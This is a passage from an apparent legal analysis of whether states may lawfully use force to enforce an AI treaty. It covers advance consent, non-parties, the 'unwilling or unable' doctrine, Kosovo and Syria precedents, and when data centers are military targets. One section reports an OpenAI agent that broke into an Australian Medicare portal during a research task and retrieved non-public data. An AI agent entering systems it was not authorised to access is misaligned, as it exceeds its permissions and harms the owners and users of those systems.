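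On July 15, 1974, officers backed by the military government in Athens overthrew the president of Cyprus. Turkey consulted Britain, which declined to intervene, and landed troops on July 20. The man the officers had installed as president resigned three days later. Turkey nevertheless launched a second offensive in August, took more than a third of the island, and still has troops there.

The Security Council demanded an immediate end to foreign military intervention on the day of the landing, and in August recorded its "formal disapproval" of the unilateral military actions. It did not rule on whether the treaty had permitted force. Supporters of advance consent can fairly note that the Council sharpened its rebuke only after the second offensive, which was much harder to describe as restoring the constitution. But the episode also shows that a stated purpose does little to restrain an army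 once it has landed. MIRI's ban on annexation and regime change would rely on similar self-restraint, although an air raid would at least leave no troops behind.

The African Union's Constitutive Act, adopted in 2000, is more explicit. Article 4(h) gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state, by decision of its Assembly, in response to war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. The clause is better evidence than the Cyprus treaty that states may consent to force in advance, because dozens of governments accepted it and it leaves the decision to a collective body.

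The African Union came closest to using Article 4(h) in Burundi. In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 and threatened to invoke the article if the government did not accept the force. Burundi refused, and the following month African leaders decided not to send troops without its agreement.

The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) adopted a protocol in 1999 that allows its members to approve military intervention in a member state by a two-thirds vote. The grounds include massive human rights violations and the overthrow of an elected government. In January 2017, ECOWAS troops entered the Gambia after Yahya Jammeh lost an election and refused to step down. But Adama Barrow, whom the Security Council had recognized as president, had invited them, so the protocol was not the only possible legal basis for the operation.

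When soldiers overthrew Niger's president in July 2023, ECOWAS gave them a week to restore him or face possible military action, but it did not invade. Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso left the organization in January 2025.

Erika de Wet, who wrote *Military Assistance on Request and the Use of Force* (2020), has studied how far the operations of African regional organizations depend on the consent of a recognized government. In the cases here, that consent seems to matter more than the treaties. African states have written advance consent into their treaties, but they hesitated to send troops against a government that objected. Kritsiotis, Corten and Fox (2023) describe a growing role for the Security Council in judging whether an invitation to intervene is valid, in conflicts including Mali, Iraq, Syria and Yemen. A dispute over consent under an AI treaty could therefore end up before the Security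 Council, which the force clause was meant to bypass.

The African clauses may still be valid. Governments may have held back because they feared casualties or doubted that they would win. But a coalition that bombed an objecting party's data center would have no clear precedent from either organization.

### States that never joined

Article XII applies to everyone, "whether a Party or a non-Party", but consent cannot justify using force against non-parties. A state outside the treaty that has not agreed to the compute cap has not agreed to be attacked for exceeding it, and under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention the parties cannot agree on its behalf.

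The promise not to retaliate likewise binds only the parties. It could keep them from helping a non-party that was struck, but it could not take away the non-party's own right of self-defense. If the strike was unlawful, the non-party could lawfully shoot down the bombers and ask other non-parties to help.

This gap is the most damaging one for MIRI's proposal, because the states most likely to need stopping are those outside the treaty. Parties open their data centers to inspectors and register their chips, so a government that intends to build superintelligence has good reason not to sign. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. By their account, a treaty enforceable only against its members would therefore fail.

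The draft also tries to prevent states from escaping enforcement by withdrawing. A party may leave on twelve months' notice, during which it must hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable, but it remains subject to protective actions afterwards. The notice period is reasonable, since the state is still bound while it runs. It is much harder to see how a state's consent to protective actions could outlast its membership. Scher and colleagues cite the 2006 sanctions on North Korea, which came after it had announced its withdrawal from the NPT. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions, and it can bind a state whether or not that state has signed a particular treaty. The sanctions also did not authorize an attack.

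Parties can lawfully put pressure on outsiders. If their trade agreements allow it, they may refuse to sell outsiders AI chips, as the draft requires. They may also offer access to monitored computing in return for joining. An outsider can accept the rules by written declaration without becoming a party, and MIRI suggests a similar arrangement for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. All of these depend on the outsider choosing to cooperate or being unable to get chips elsewhere.

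### Which clause would stand the best chance?

The legally safest clause would refer violators to the Security Council. The permanent members could also promise not to veto action against a state that the treaty's inspectors had found in breach. Only a referral clause could lead to lawful force against a non-party without a claim of self-defense.

If the parties insisted on allowing force without Security Council authorization, they would do best to limit it to declared data centers, require a finding by a body the attacker does not control, and ask the host government to confirm its consent before the operation. Such a clause would probably be valid. It would mostly help a government that wanted a data center on its territory shut down but could not do so alone.

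Scher and colleagues mention another option that avoids most of these problems. Parties could place their important AI infrastructure in third countries, which would confiscate or destroy it if the owner left the treaty. The host would be acting on its own territory, so it would not need to use force in another country, and the owners could waive their property claims in advance without affecting the ban on force. This clause has the strongest legal footing of those that would still work after the violator had changed its mind. However, the United States and China would have to be willing to keep their best chips abroad, and the arrangement would not affect a state that made its own chips and never joined.

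## May a state strike a private AI project that the host government will not stop?

An AI treaty would bind governments, but private companies build most advanced AI. If a company trained a forbidden model and its government did nothing, a coalition that bombed only the company would still be using force on the host state's territory, which Article 2(4) protects even if the host had no part in the project. Some governments claim a right to attack terrorists abroad when the host state is "unwilling or unable" to stop them. Other governments reject that claim, and it is weaker against an AI company, because a company that trains a model has not attacked anyone.

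### A claim made for armed groups

The American lawyer Ashley Deeks (2012), in *Unwilling or Unable*, traces the claim to the old law of neutrality. A neutral state had to keep warring armies from using its territory, and if it failed, the side harmed could act against its enemy there. States later extended this reasoning to rebels and terrorists. Israel used the argument to justify its attacks on Palestinian and Hezbollah fighters in Lebanon, Turkey its raids on Kurdish fighters in Iraq, and Russia its bombing of Chechen rebels in Georgia in 2002.

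In its basic form, the claim is that a state that suffers an armed attack by a private group based abroad must first find out whether the host state will suppress the group. The victim may use force on the host's territory only if the host will not, and that force must be necessary, proportionate and directed at the group.

Deeks thought this too vague to restrain anyone, so she proposed six factors. The victim state should seek the host's consent or cooperation first, and consider how serious and how close the threat is. It should ask the host to act and allow it a reasonable time. It should fairly assess the host's control of the area, any plan the host puts forward, and how the host has responded to similar requests before. Deeks drew these factors mainly from how intervening states had justified their own actions, and she accepts that this makes the factors favor those states.

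The claim became prominent in September 2014, when the United States began bombing the Islamic State in Syria. The United States told the Security Council that Syria's government "cannot and will not confront these safe havens effectively itself". Olivier Corten (2016) replies in *The ‘Unwilling or Unable’ Test* that Syria had been fighting the Islamic State for years and asking other states for help. The United States never sought Syria's consent, the first step Deeks would require.

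Two American allies, Canada and Australia, took some time to accept the American argument. Canada's foreign minister told parliament in October 2014 that Canada had no legal basis for fighting in Syria, but in March 2015 Canada sent the Council a letter adopting the argument. Australia changed its position in much the same way. Corten attributes these changes to politics and morality, although governments sometimes change their legal views for legal reasons.

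### What the International Court of Justice has said

In 2004 the Court gave an advisory opinion on the barrier Israel was building in the West Bank, which Israel defended as a response to Palestinian attacks. The Court said that Article 51 recognizes self-defense against an armed attack "by one State against another State", and that Israel had not blamed a foreign state for the attacks. It also noted that the attacks came from territory Israel controlled, so the opinion may apply less to attacks from abroad. Judge Rosalyn Higgins objected that nothing in the text of Article 51 requires the attacker to be a state.

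The Court returned to the problem in 2005, in Congo's case against Uganda. Rebels based in Congo had attacked Uganda, but the Court found that Congo was not responsible for those attacks, so Uganda had no right of self-defense against Congo. The Court declined to decide whether a state may ever use force against large-scale attacks by irregular forces, though two judges wrote separately that it may.

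Corten relies more on another part of that judgment. Uganda had complained that Congo tolerated the rebels. The Court replied that neither government had been able to stop them in such remote terrain, and that failing to stop a group is different from tolerating it. On this view, a host owes its neighbors a reasonable effort to stop such groups, but does not break the law if the effort fails. Christakis, in *Challenging the “Unwilling or Unable” Test*, calls it risky and even absurd to demand success, since Western leaders often say that eliminating terrorism at home is long and difficult work.

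Corten also points out that, under the Court's decisions, a host that arms a group commits an armed attack only if it also sent the group or was substantially involved in what the group did. It would be strange if force were easier to justify against a host that had only failed to defeat the group than against one that had armed it.

Supporters of the claim answer that the victim of an armed attack has a right of self-defense even if the attacker is a private group. In their view, the host's conduct affects only whether force is necessary, which it would not be if the host were about to deal with the group itself. They add that the Security Council recognized the right of self-defense the day after a private group carried out the attacks of September 11, 2001. Without such a right, they argue, a state might have to endure repeated attacks because its neighbor was too weak to prevent them.

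Corten argues that necessity has only ever limited self-defense and cannot create a right to bomb a country that has attacked nobody. A contributor to Just Security, an online law journal, objects that the American position does not explain what happens to the host's rights, including its right to defend itself against the intervening state. Ohlin (2022) thinks an unwilling host may lose some protection because it is culpable. A host that is merely unable has done nothing wrong, so he suggests that in that case the victim and the host may have equal rights against each other.

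The supporters seem to have a reasonable case when a group is killing people across a border and nobody else can stop it. But they agree with their critics that somebody must first have committed an armed attack or be about to commit one.

### How many governments accept it?

No official tally exists, but Corten reviewed the letters and debates at the UN from August 2014 to January 2016, and some statements made elsewhere. The table sorts the states he names by what they said or did about the bombing of Syria.

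| Position | States | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Invoked the claim at the UN | Australia, Canada, Turkey, United States | 4 |
| Invoked it by implication | Germany | 1 |
| Joined the bombing but did not invoke the claim at the UN | Bahrain, Britain, Denmark, France, Jordan, Morocco, Netherlands, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | 10 |
| Objected to strikes without Syria's consent | Argentina, Cuba, Ecuador, Iran, Russia, Syria, Venezuela | 7 |

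Five governments relied on the claim and seven objected to the strikes, while most governments did neither. Some objectors were inconsistent. Russia, for example, called American strikes without Syria's consent an act of aggression, although it had made the same kind of claim against Georgia twelve years earlier.

The number of states that support the "unwilling or unable" test depends on whether one counts those that joined military action without giving a legal reason. In their survey *Who Is on Board with "Unwilling or Unable"?*, Deeks and a colleague refer to a "growing number of States". In Opinio Juris' *The Absence of Practice Supporting the “Unwilling or Unable” Test* (2015), Kevin Jon Heller accuses Deeks of counting Arab governments as supporters simply because they had attacked the Islamic State in Syria. He does count Britain as an official supporter, although Corten found nothing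 about the test in its letters. In December 2015 the Arab League condemned a Turkish incursion into Iraq that Turkey had justified partly by Iraq's lack of control, which is some evidence against Deeks's reading. Brunnée and Toope (2018), in *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors*, find that support for the test is neither consistent nor widespread.

Mexico has tried to stop others from reading silence as consent. In February 2021 it called an informal Security Council meeting on the subject, open to all UN members (United Nations, 2021). In a 2025 position paper, it argued that states' silence about Article 51 letters cannot make new law, because the Council handles the letters so opaquely that most governments have no real chance to respond. A coalition that used the claim against an AI company would be extending a rule that many governments have never accepted.

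### Applying the claim to an AI company

Suppose a company in a state outside the treaty is training a model above the cap, and the coalition accepts Deeks's version of the test. The first requirement is an armed attack by the company. Terrorist groups usually meet this requirement easily, since they have killed people and say they will do it again, but the company has only run computers in its own building. If the company does not mean to harm anyone, the coalition would also face the doubts about accidents and imminence that weaken any self-defense claim against an AI project. Deeks advises a state to be particularly careful when a group has not attacked before, because the state then has no record from which to judge the host.

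A breach in Australia suggests how far the harm AI companies have already caused falls short of an armed attack. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

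Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government ordered a review and sought advice on whether anyone had committed a crime. Both are ordinary responses to a suspected crime. A foreign company's system entered a government computer without permission, but the breach fell far short of an armed attack because nobody was hurt and nothing was destroyed. A system that crashed hospital equipment in several countries would be a much harder case.

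If there were an armed attack, the coalition would next have to ask the host to stop the company. This request matters because the host may not know what the company is doing. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by August, but the company did not tell Australia until September 10. OpenAI's chief strategy officer later agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach otherwise (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

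Deeks would let a state skip the request if asking would be futile or dangerous, for example because the host might tip off the group. The United States did not warn Pakistan before it killed Osama bin Laden there in 2011. A coalition could argue that a warning would give the company time to copy its model weights to another country. That concern is serious if the government and the company are working together, but it is a much weaker excuse if the government can seal the building before the company hears about the request.

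The coalition would then have to decide whether the host was unwilling or only slow. A government may need a court order to close a data center, and a judge may want weeks to consider the evidence. Deeks would set the time allowed by how soon the attack was expected, so a host could have months to respond to a distant danger and hardly any time if people were already dying. She also says that when in doubt, the victim should accept the host's plan and see whether it works. If the host offered to install inspectors and limit the company's electricity, the coalition could not call it unwilling merely because the coalition preferred to destroy the building.

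When Russia bombed Georgia in 2002, it said Georgia could not control the valley where Chechen rebels were hiding. But the United States had just begun training Georgia's army to do so, and Deeks suggests this may be one reason other states condemned the bombing. A host that had recently hired AI inspectors or asked for foreign experts would have a similar answer to the claim that it could not stop an AI project.

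As with any claim of self-defense, the force must also be able to end the danger. If copies of the model already existed elsewhere, the host could fairly ask why its territory had been chosen.

### Hosts that cannot regulate and hosts that have not joined

Governments should be unable to stop AI projects less often than they are unable to stop terrorists. Armed groups often hide in mountains or deserts where the government has no police, while a large data center needs roads, staff and a connection to the power grid. A government that controls its capital can usually shut the data center down. But the government may lack people who can tell what the computers are doing, or depend so heavily on a foreign company that it is afraid to intervene. In either case, the coalition could offer inspectors, money or a replacement investor, and it would struggle to show that force was necessary until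 it had tried such offers.

A state that has declined to join the treaty may be able to shut the company down but see no reason to. It is unwilling in the ordinary sense, but in the legal argument "unwilling" describes a state that refuses to stop armed attacks on other countries. Every state has a duty not to tolerate such attacks, but no similar duty requires a state to enforce a compute cap it never accepted. Ohlin's reason for acting against unwilling hosts would not apply either, because a state is not culpable for a lawful choice.

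A treaty party that protected its own company would breach the treaty, but the breach would not be an armed attack either. If the host had directed the company to attack another state, the attack would count as the host's own, and the victim could rely on ordinary self-defense without the unwilling-or-unable claim. Subsidies, cheap electricity and government contracts would not be enough to show that the host directed the attack, since the Court does not treat even the supply of weapons to rebels as an armed attack.

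### What the host owes its neighbors

Under international law, a host state must take reasonable care to prevent activities on its territory, including those of private companies, from seriously harming other states. Lawyers call this duty due diligence. The classic case about a private business is the Trail Smelter arbitration between the United States and Canada. Fumes from a smelter in British Columbia had damaged farms in Washington State. In 1941 the tribunal held Canada responsible for the company's conduct and set rules for how the smelter could operate. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' greenhouse gas emissions.

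The Court's 1949 merits judgment in the Corfu Channel case is even more relevant to a strike. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed more than forty sailors. The Court held Albania liable because it must have known about the mines and had given no warning, and later ordered it to pay Britain about £844,000. But the Court also found that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sending its navy back to sweep the channel without permission. Britain's good claim against Albania did not entitle it to act by force in Albanian waters. Brunnée and Toope cite the case for the traditional view that a host state that fails to prevent harm is legally responsible and may face countermeasures short of force.

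For a government worried about AI, the duty to prevent harm to other states has an advantage over self-defense because it applies before any harm occurs. In 2001 the International Law Commission drafted articles on hazardous activities under which a host state would have to assess the risk, require a permit, and notify and consult the states that might be harmed. The articles are not a treaty, and they cover only harm through physical consequences, which may exclude damage that stays inside computers. Still, a government that let a company train a very dangerous model without any safety assessment might already be in breach of the duty. Its neighbors could prove this much more easily than an imminent armed attack.

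Getting a remedy would be harder. The Court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general. An AI treaty could give the Court jurisdiction over disputes between its parties. The Court could then issue a binding interim order requiring a host to suspend a training run while it considered the case. If the host ignored the order, the other parties could take peaceful countermeasures. Compensation would suit an accident that damaged a hospital network or a stock exchange. For people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, only suspending the training run would help, and that would depend on the host obeying the order.

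## Could an unlawful strike still be accepted as legitimate?

Governments sometimes tolerate a use of force that they do not consider lawful. The best-known case is NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, which an independent commission called "illegal but legitimate". A strike on an AI project by a broad coalition could meet several of the commission's conditions for legitimacy. But it would probably fail the first, because security forces were already killing people in Kosovo, whereas the harm from an AI project would be a forecast that many experts dispute.

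### Bombing without authorization

Kosovo, a province of Serbia with an ethnic Albanian majority, lost its autonomy as Yugoslavia broke up. In 1998 Yugoslav and Serbian forces fought an Albanian guerrilla movement there and drove hundreds of thousands of civilians from their homes. That September the Security Council declared the situation a threat to the peace and demanded that Yugoslavia withdraw the units it was using against civilians, but it did not authorize force. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos's *The Kosovo Crisis* recounts what followed. In January 1999 Yugoslav forces killed 45 people in the village of Račak, where international monitors found evidence of unlawful killings and mutilation. Yugoslavia then refused to sign a settlement at talks in Rambouillet, France, and NATO began bombing on March 24.

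NATO did not ask the UN Security Council for authorization, because Russia would have vetoed it. On the first day of the bombing, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan regretted that Yugoslavia had rejected a settlement but insisted that the Council should be involved in any decision to use force (United Nations, *Secretary-General Deeply Regrets Yugoslav Rejection of Political Settlement*, 1999).

Two days later Russia, Belarus and India asked the Council to call the bombing a flagrant violation of the UN Charter and demand that it stop. Only China, Namibia and Russia voted for the proposal, and the other twelve members voted against it (United Nations, *Security Council Rejects Demand for Cessation of Use of Force*, 1999). Seven of the twelve were outside NATO: Argentina, Bahrain, Brazil, Gabon, Gambia, Malaysia and Slovenia. *Russia's Move To End Strikes Loses* (Miller, 1999) reported that the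 scale of the defeat surprised many diplomats.

The vote did not mean that twelve governments thought the bombing lawful. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos list Argentina and Gabon among the states that had opposed the attacks in the Council two days earlier, and find that the overwhelming majority of reactions from outside NATO were critical. A government might well have thought the bombing illegal but declined to condemn it because doing so would have helped Slobodan Milosevic, Yugoslavia's president.

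NATO never set out a full legal argument of its own for bombing Yugoslavia. Britain and Belgium claimed a right to use force to avert a humanitarian catastrophe, France relied on earlier UN Security Council resolutions, and the United States cited "a number of factors". France, Germany and Belgium said that the campaign should not become a precedent. Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members at the International Court of Justice, but the Court found that it lacked jurisdiction, so it never decided whether the bombing was lawful.

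### "Illegal but legitimate"

The Independent International Commission on Kosovo labeled the campaign "illegal but legitimate" in *The Kosovo Report* (2000). Sweden's prime minister had initiated the Commission, and its members came from Western and non-Western countries. They considered the bombing illegal because the Security Council had not approved it beforehand, but legitimate because diplomatic options had been exhausted and the campaign freed most of Kosovo's people from long oppression.

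The Commission did not think the campaign had gone well. NATO had expected a few days of bombing to be enough, but it took 78. The air strikes killed about 500 civilians. The Commission estimated that around 10,000 people were killed in Kosovo between late March and mid-June 1999, the vast majority of them Kosovo Albanians killed by Yugoslav forces. Some 863,000 civilians fled or were driven abroad. In the Commission's view, the bombing did not provoke the Yugoslav attacks, but it created conditions that made them feasible. The Commission nevertheless believed that without the intervention Kosovo would still have been under Serbian rule and in the middle of a civil war.

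Jonathan Charney, an American international lawyer, disputed much of this in *Anticipatory Humanitarian Intervention in Kosovo* (1999). He pointed out that most of the atrocities in the international indictment of Milosevic came after the bombing had begun. Before that, unarmed monitors had been fairly effective at preventing widespread killing, until NATO's plans forced them to leave. Governments considered an oil embargo only once the bombing had started. He thought NATO had acted largely on a forecast of what Yugoslavia would do, and he called this kind of intervention "a particularly dangerous permutation of an already problematic concept".

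If Charney is right, the Kosovo intervention is more like a strike on an AI project than it first appears. But the forecast of atrocities in 1999 had far better support. The Yugoslav government had backed ethnic cleansing in Bosnia a few years earlier, its forces had already displaced more than 400,000 people in Kosovo, and the Security Council had warned of a humanitarian catastrophe. No AI system has a comparable record of killing people, so governments would have to rely much more on expert argument.

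### An exception or a new rule?

Lawyers who sympathized with NATO disagreed about what to do with the Kosovo precedent. Bruno Simma, a German international lawyer, wrote that "only a thin red line" separated the bombing from legality. In Simma (1999), *NATO, the UN and the Use of Force*, he distinguished breaking the law for reasons as convincing as those in Kosovo from making such breaches a general policy. He thought the rules would suffer less if breaches stayed rare.

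The Italian judge Antonio Cassese agreed that the bombing was illegal but thought it morally justified. In *Ex iniuria ius oritur*, however, Cassese (1999) denied that the breach was minor or could be kept exceptional. He asked what would restrain powerful states next time, once they had found that they could ignore the Charter without censure. He thought the breach might gradually lead to a new rule allowing force against atrocities under strict conditions. The atrocities would have to amount to crimes against humanity, the Council would have to be deadlocked, and a group of states would have to act, not one dominant power with an ally or client. Most UN members would have to support the operation or at least not oppose it.

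Cassese believed that Kosovo had met this last requirement. He cited the vote of March 26 and noted that no state had asked for an emergency meeting of the General Assembly. He was writing soon after the bombing began, and governments' statements over the following months do not fit his view well. On April 9 the Non-Aligned Movement, which then had 114 members, called for an immediate end to the fighting and reaffirmed that the Security Council had primary responsibility for peace. In September the foreign ministers of the Group of 77, which represents more than 130 developing countries, rejected the "so-called right of humanitarian intervention" as having no basis in the Charter or international law.

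These statements count heavily against a new legal rule, which would need broad acceptance among states. They are weaker evidence about legitimacy, because a government can reject a general right and still be relieved that somebody acted in a particular case. Charney suggested that the best way to limit abuse may be to keep intervention illegal, so that states have to break the law in extreme circumstances. On that view, an attacker must expect condemnation and think the danger grave enough to act anyway.

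### The decision returns to the Council

The Kosovo Commission wanted to close the gap between law and legitimacy. It hoped the General Assembly would adopt a declaration on humanitarian intervention and states would eventually amend the Charter. In 2001 a Canadian-sponsored commission recast humanitarian intervention as a "responsibility to protect". It argued that each state must protect its own people and that other states may have to step in if it fails. It preferred Security Council authorization but warned that states might act without it if the Council did nothing.

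The UN's members adopted only part of this at their World Summit in 2005. They accepted that a state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They said they were prepared to act together "through the Security Council", case by case, if a state manifestly failed to do so. They did not endorse intervention without the Council's approval.

In 2011 the Council authorized force to protect civilians in Libya, with Russia and China abstaining. NATO's campaign helped rebels overthrow the government, and Russia and China complained that NATO had gone far beyond the mandate. They later vetoed a series of resolutions on Syria.

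The responsibility to protect therefore offers little support for bombing a data center without Security Council authorization. Building a dangerous AI model is not one of the four crimes. States could add a fifth category for dangers to human survival, but unless they also abandoned the 2005 compromise, the Council would still make the decision and any permanent member could veto it.

### Syria's chemical weapons

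The American-led strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018 more closely resemble enforcing an AI treaty, because they responded to breaches of a weapons ban. Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of an American attack. Nearly every country belongs to the convention, which provides for referring serious violations to the General Assembly and the Security Council but does not authorize its members to bomb a violator. A 2013 Council resolution also warned Syria of measures under the UN Charter if it did not comply, but left those measures to a later decision.

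In April 2017 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed more than 80 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base from which it said the attack had come. President Trump said that preventing the use and spread of chemical weapons was a vital national security interest. His government did not explain which rule of international law allowed the strike.

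A year later a chlorine attack killed more than 40 people in Douma, near Damascus. On April 14, 2018, the United States, Britain and France struck three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons program. France cited Syria's breaches of the convention and of the Council's resolution, but did not identify a rule that let other states respond with force. The legal opinion the United States published concerned the president's powers under the American Constitution.

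Only Britain made a full legal argument. It claimed that international law permits force without the Council's authorization to relieve overwhelming suffering, on three conditions. There must be convincing evidence, generally accepted by the international community as a whole, of extreme, large-scale distress that needs immediate relief. It must be objectively clear that nothing short of force would save lives. The force must be necessary, proportionate and strictly limited to relieving the suffering. Dapo Akande, an Oxford law professor, advised a leading opposition politician that few states accept such a right. He added that the strikes had not brought immediate relief to anyone and had come before international inspectors could reach the site.

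Russia asked the Council to condemn the 2018 strikes as aggression. Three members voted for its draft, eight voted against and four abstained. NATO and the European Union backed the attackers or expressed understanding, but most of the governments that supported the strikes did not say they were lawful. Russia, Iran, China and Bolivia were among the states that called the strikes unlawful.

The strikes on Syria show how far governments will tolerate an unlawful strike when it is brief, the target has few allies, and the violation being punished has killed people. They also show how hard it is to turn that tolerance into a legal right to strike. Nearly every country had accepted the ban on chemical weapons, Syria was bound by it, and doctors had treated the victims. Even so, the three attackers could not agree on a legal argument. Russia maintained that the Douma attack was staged, and inspectors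 did not name the Syrian air force as responsible until January 2023. A coalition that attacked an AI project would be enforcing a newer rule, perhaps against a state that had never accepted it, and could not cite any victims.

### The Commission's conditions applied to an AI project

The Kosovo Commission proposed three conditions that every intervention must meet and eight that add to or reduce its legitimacy. It was concerned with governments that abuse their people and states that collapse, so applying its conditions to AI extends them beyond the cases the Commission considered.

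First, there must be severe and sustained violations of human rights or humanitarian law, or a breakdown of government that exposes civilians to great suffering and risk. Training a model is neither, so a strike on an unfinished data center fails this condition. A supporter of the strike could reply that the Commission included "risk" and wanted its principles to cover imminent catastrophes as well as those under way. But the risk it described came from a state that had already failed, where civilians would normally be suffering by the time anybody intervened. A strike on an AI system that was already killing people might meet the condition.

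The second condition is that the strike's overriding aim must be to protect the victims directly. A government or coalition could credibly claim to be protecting people if it had stopped its own large training runs, but not if it was still building the same kind of model at home.

The third condition is that the method must be likely to end the catastrophe quickly while protecting civilians, and must not be used to punish the target government. Bombing would meet this condition only if it ended the project, which it could not do if copies of the model existed elsewhere.

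The table applies the eight remaining conditions to a treaty coalition that bombs an outsider's data center.

| Condition | Would the strike meet it? |
|---|---|
| A serious attempt at a peaceful solution | Yes, if the builder had refused reasonable offers such as inspections |
| An approach to the Security Council, although a veto is not decisive | Probably |
| Failure of sanctions and other lesser measures, and a much greater danger if the coalition waits | Doubtful while experts disagree about when the danger will arrive |
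| Collective authorization and participation | Yes for a broad coalition, no for a single rival |
| No condemnation by a main UN body | Uncertain, since the Council condemned the raid on Osirak |
| Stricter respect for the laws of war than in ordinary wars | Difficult if the data center also serves civilians |
| No territorial or economic goals | Doubtful if the attackers' companies compete with the builder |
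| Help with reconstruction afterwards | Yes, if the coalition paid to replace lost civilian services |

Two of these conditions are less straightforward than they appear in the table. The Commission wrote that a two-thirds majority of a "coalition of the willing" could in effect override a veto by finding that a catastrophe was present or imminent. However, a coalition chooses its own members, so their vote is weak evidence of what anyone else thinks.

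The condition on economic goals is harder to satisfy for AI than it was for Kosovo, a poor province from which nobody expected NATO to profit much. Destroying a competitor's most advanced data center could be worth billions to companies in the attacking countries, even if their governments sincerely feared the model. Those governments could make their motives more believable by applying the same cap at home and letting outsiders inspect their data centers.

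### Would a danger to everyone win more support?

Advocates of enforcement can argue that Kosovo is too pessimistic a guide. The people at risk in 1999 lived in one small province, and most governments had more to fear from a new right of intervention than from Milosevic. If superintelligence could kill everyone, Brazilians and Indonesians would be in as much danger as Americans, so their governments would have a selfish reason to support a strike. The complaint of double standards would also lose some of its force, because a strike that protected everyone would not favor European lives over African ones. Nelson Mandela raised that complaint at the Commission's final seminar in Johannesburg, where he contrasted the intervention in Kosovo with the lack of one in Sierra Leone.

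This is a good argument if other governments share the forecast. But then many would probably have joined the treaty already, and the coalition could ask them before it acted. The General Assembly can meet in emergency session when a veto blocks the Council. On the usual view, it cannot make an unlawful attack lawful, but a two-thirds vote there would be much better evidence of legitimacy than a vote within the coalition. If the coalition expected to lose such a vote, it would have little basis for claiming to act for humanity.

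If governments did not share the forecast, the size of the danger would do much less to make a strike seem legitimate. A country that expected cheaper medicine or faster growth from a foreign AI project would see a strike as an attack on its own prospects. Many would suspect the leading AI powers of protecting their lead. In Johannesburg, the African and other participants who criticized humanitarian intervention mostly saw it as a tool of Western powers, even though they were discussing a campaign against visible atrocities.

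### Who else could use the exception?

Charney warned that if states could intervene without proof of widespread atrocities, dominant powers could use force for purposes that international law clearly forbids. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 partly supports his warning. In the speech announcing it, Vladimir Putin recalled that NATO had bombed Belgrade without the Security Council's approval, and said that Russia was protecting people from genocide. He formally claimed self-defense and might well have invaded without the Kosovo precedent, but the precedent made it easier for him to accuse his critics of hypocrisy.

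An AI exception would be easier to abuse. Journalists and investigators could check Putin's claim of genocide against what was happening in eastern Ukraine. A claim that a rival's next model will be uncontrollable may be impossible to check before the strike, and any country with a large enough data center could be accused of building such a model. Only a few states could launch a long-range strike over such a claim, and some of them have leading AI projects.

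Requiring a finding by independent inspectors and a vote of the General Assembly would reduce the danger of abuse. But defenders of the Kosovo intervention usually called it a rare emergency, which Simma thought the law could survive. A coalition that announced in advance it would bomb every forbidden cluster would be adopting the general policy he warned against. It would also have to make that threat long before anyone could know whether a particular project met the conditions.

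## When is a data center a lawful target under the laws of war?

A government with a lawful or widely accepted reason to use force would still have to choose a lawful target. The laws of war allow attacks only on military objectives, and a data center becomes one only if it helps armed forces fight, or soon will. A data center that trains a dangerous model for civilian customers is not a military objective, no matter how many people the model might kill. Lawyers have had real cases to argue about since March 2026, when Iran attacked commercial data centers in the Gulf. Russia and Ukraine bombed each other's data centers that autumn.

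### A first strike starts an armed conflict

These rules apply even without a declaration of war. An armed conflict exists once one state engages in hostilities against another, so an airstrike on a foreign data center in peacetime would start one. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies this rule to the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Iran began an armed conflict with each when it bombarded their territory in response to the American and Israeli attack of February 28.

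From that moment the rules would bind both sides, even if one of them was a coalition acting for the Security Council. If the coalition's air force had used a commercial cloud service to plan the raid, the data centers that ran the planning software could also become lawful targets for the other side.

### The two-part test

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, defines a military objective by two conditions. The object must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The United States, Israel and Iran never joined the Protocol. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards the definition as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty, according to *Military objectives*,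 from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defense center in Estonia.

Whether a commercial data center is a lawful target depends mainly on its "use", meaning what armed forces do with it now, and its "purpose", meaning what they will do with it later. Just Security counts storing military intelligence, planning operations and running military AI as effective contributions to military action. A contract between the owner and an army is not enough, because the particular building has to serve the army. Having once trained a model that soldiers now use elsewhere is not enough either, because destroying the building would no longer hinder them.

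An attack on a military objective is still unlawful if the attackers expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage". Attackers must also take feasible precautions, such as checking the target and choosing weapons that spare civilians. Under the prevailing view, if they doubt whether an object is military, they must presume it is civilian. The US Defense Department adopted that presumption only in 2023. The amount of doubt that rules out an attack depends partly on how many civilians would suffer if the attacker were wrong.

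These checks are unusually difficult for data centers, because operators move work between buildings and guard information about their customers closely.

### The attacks of 2026

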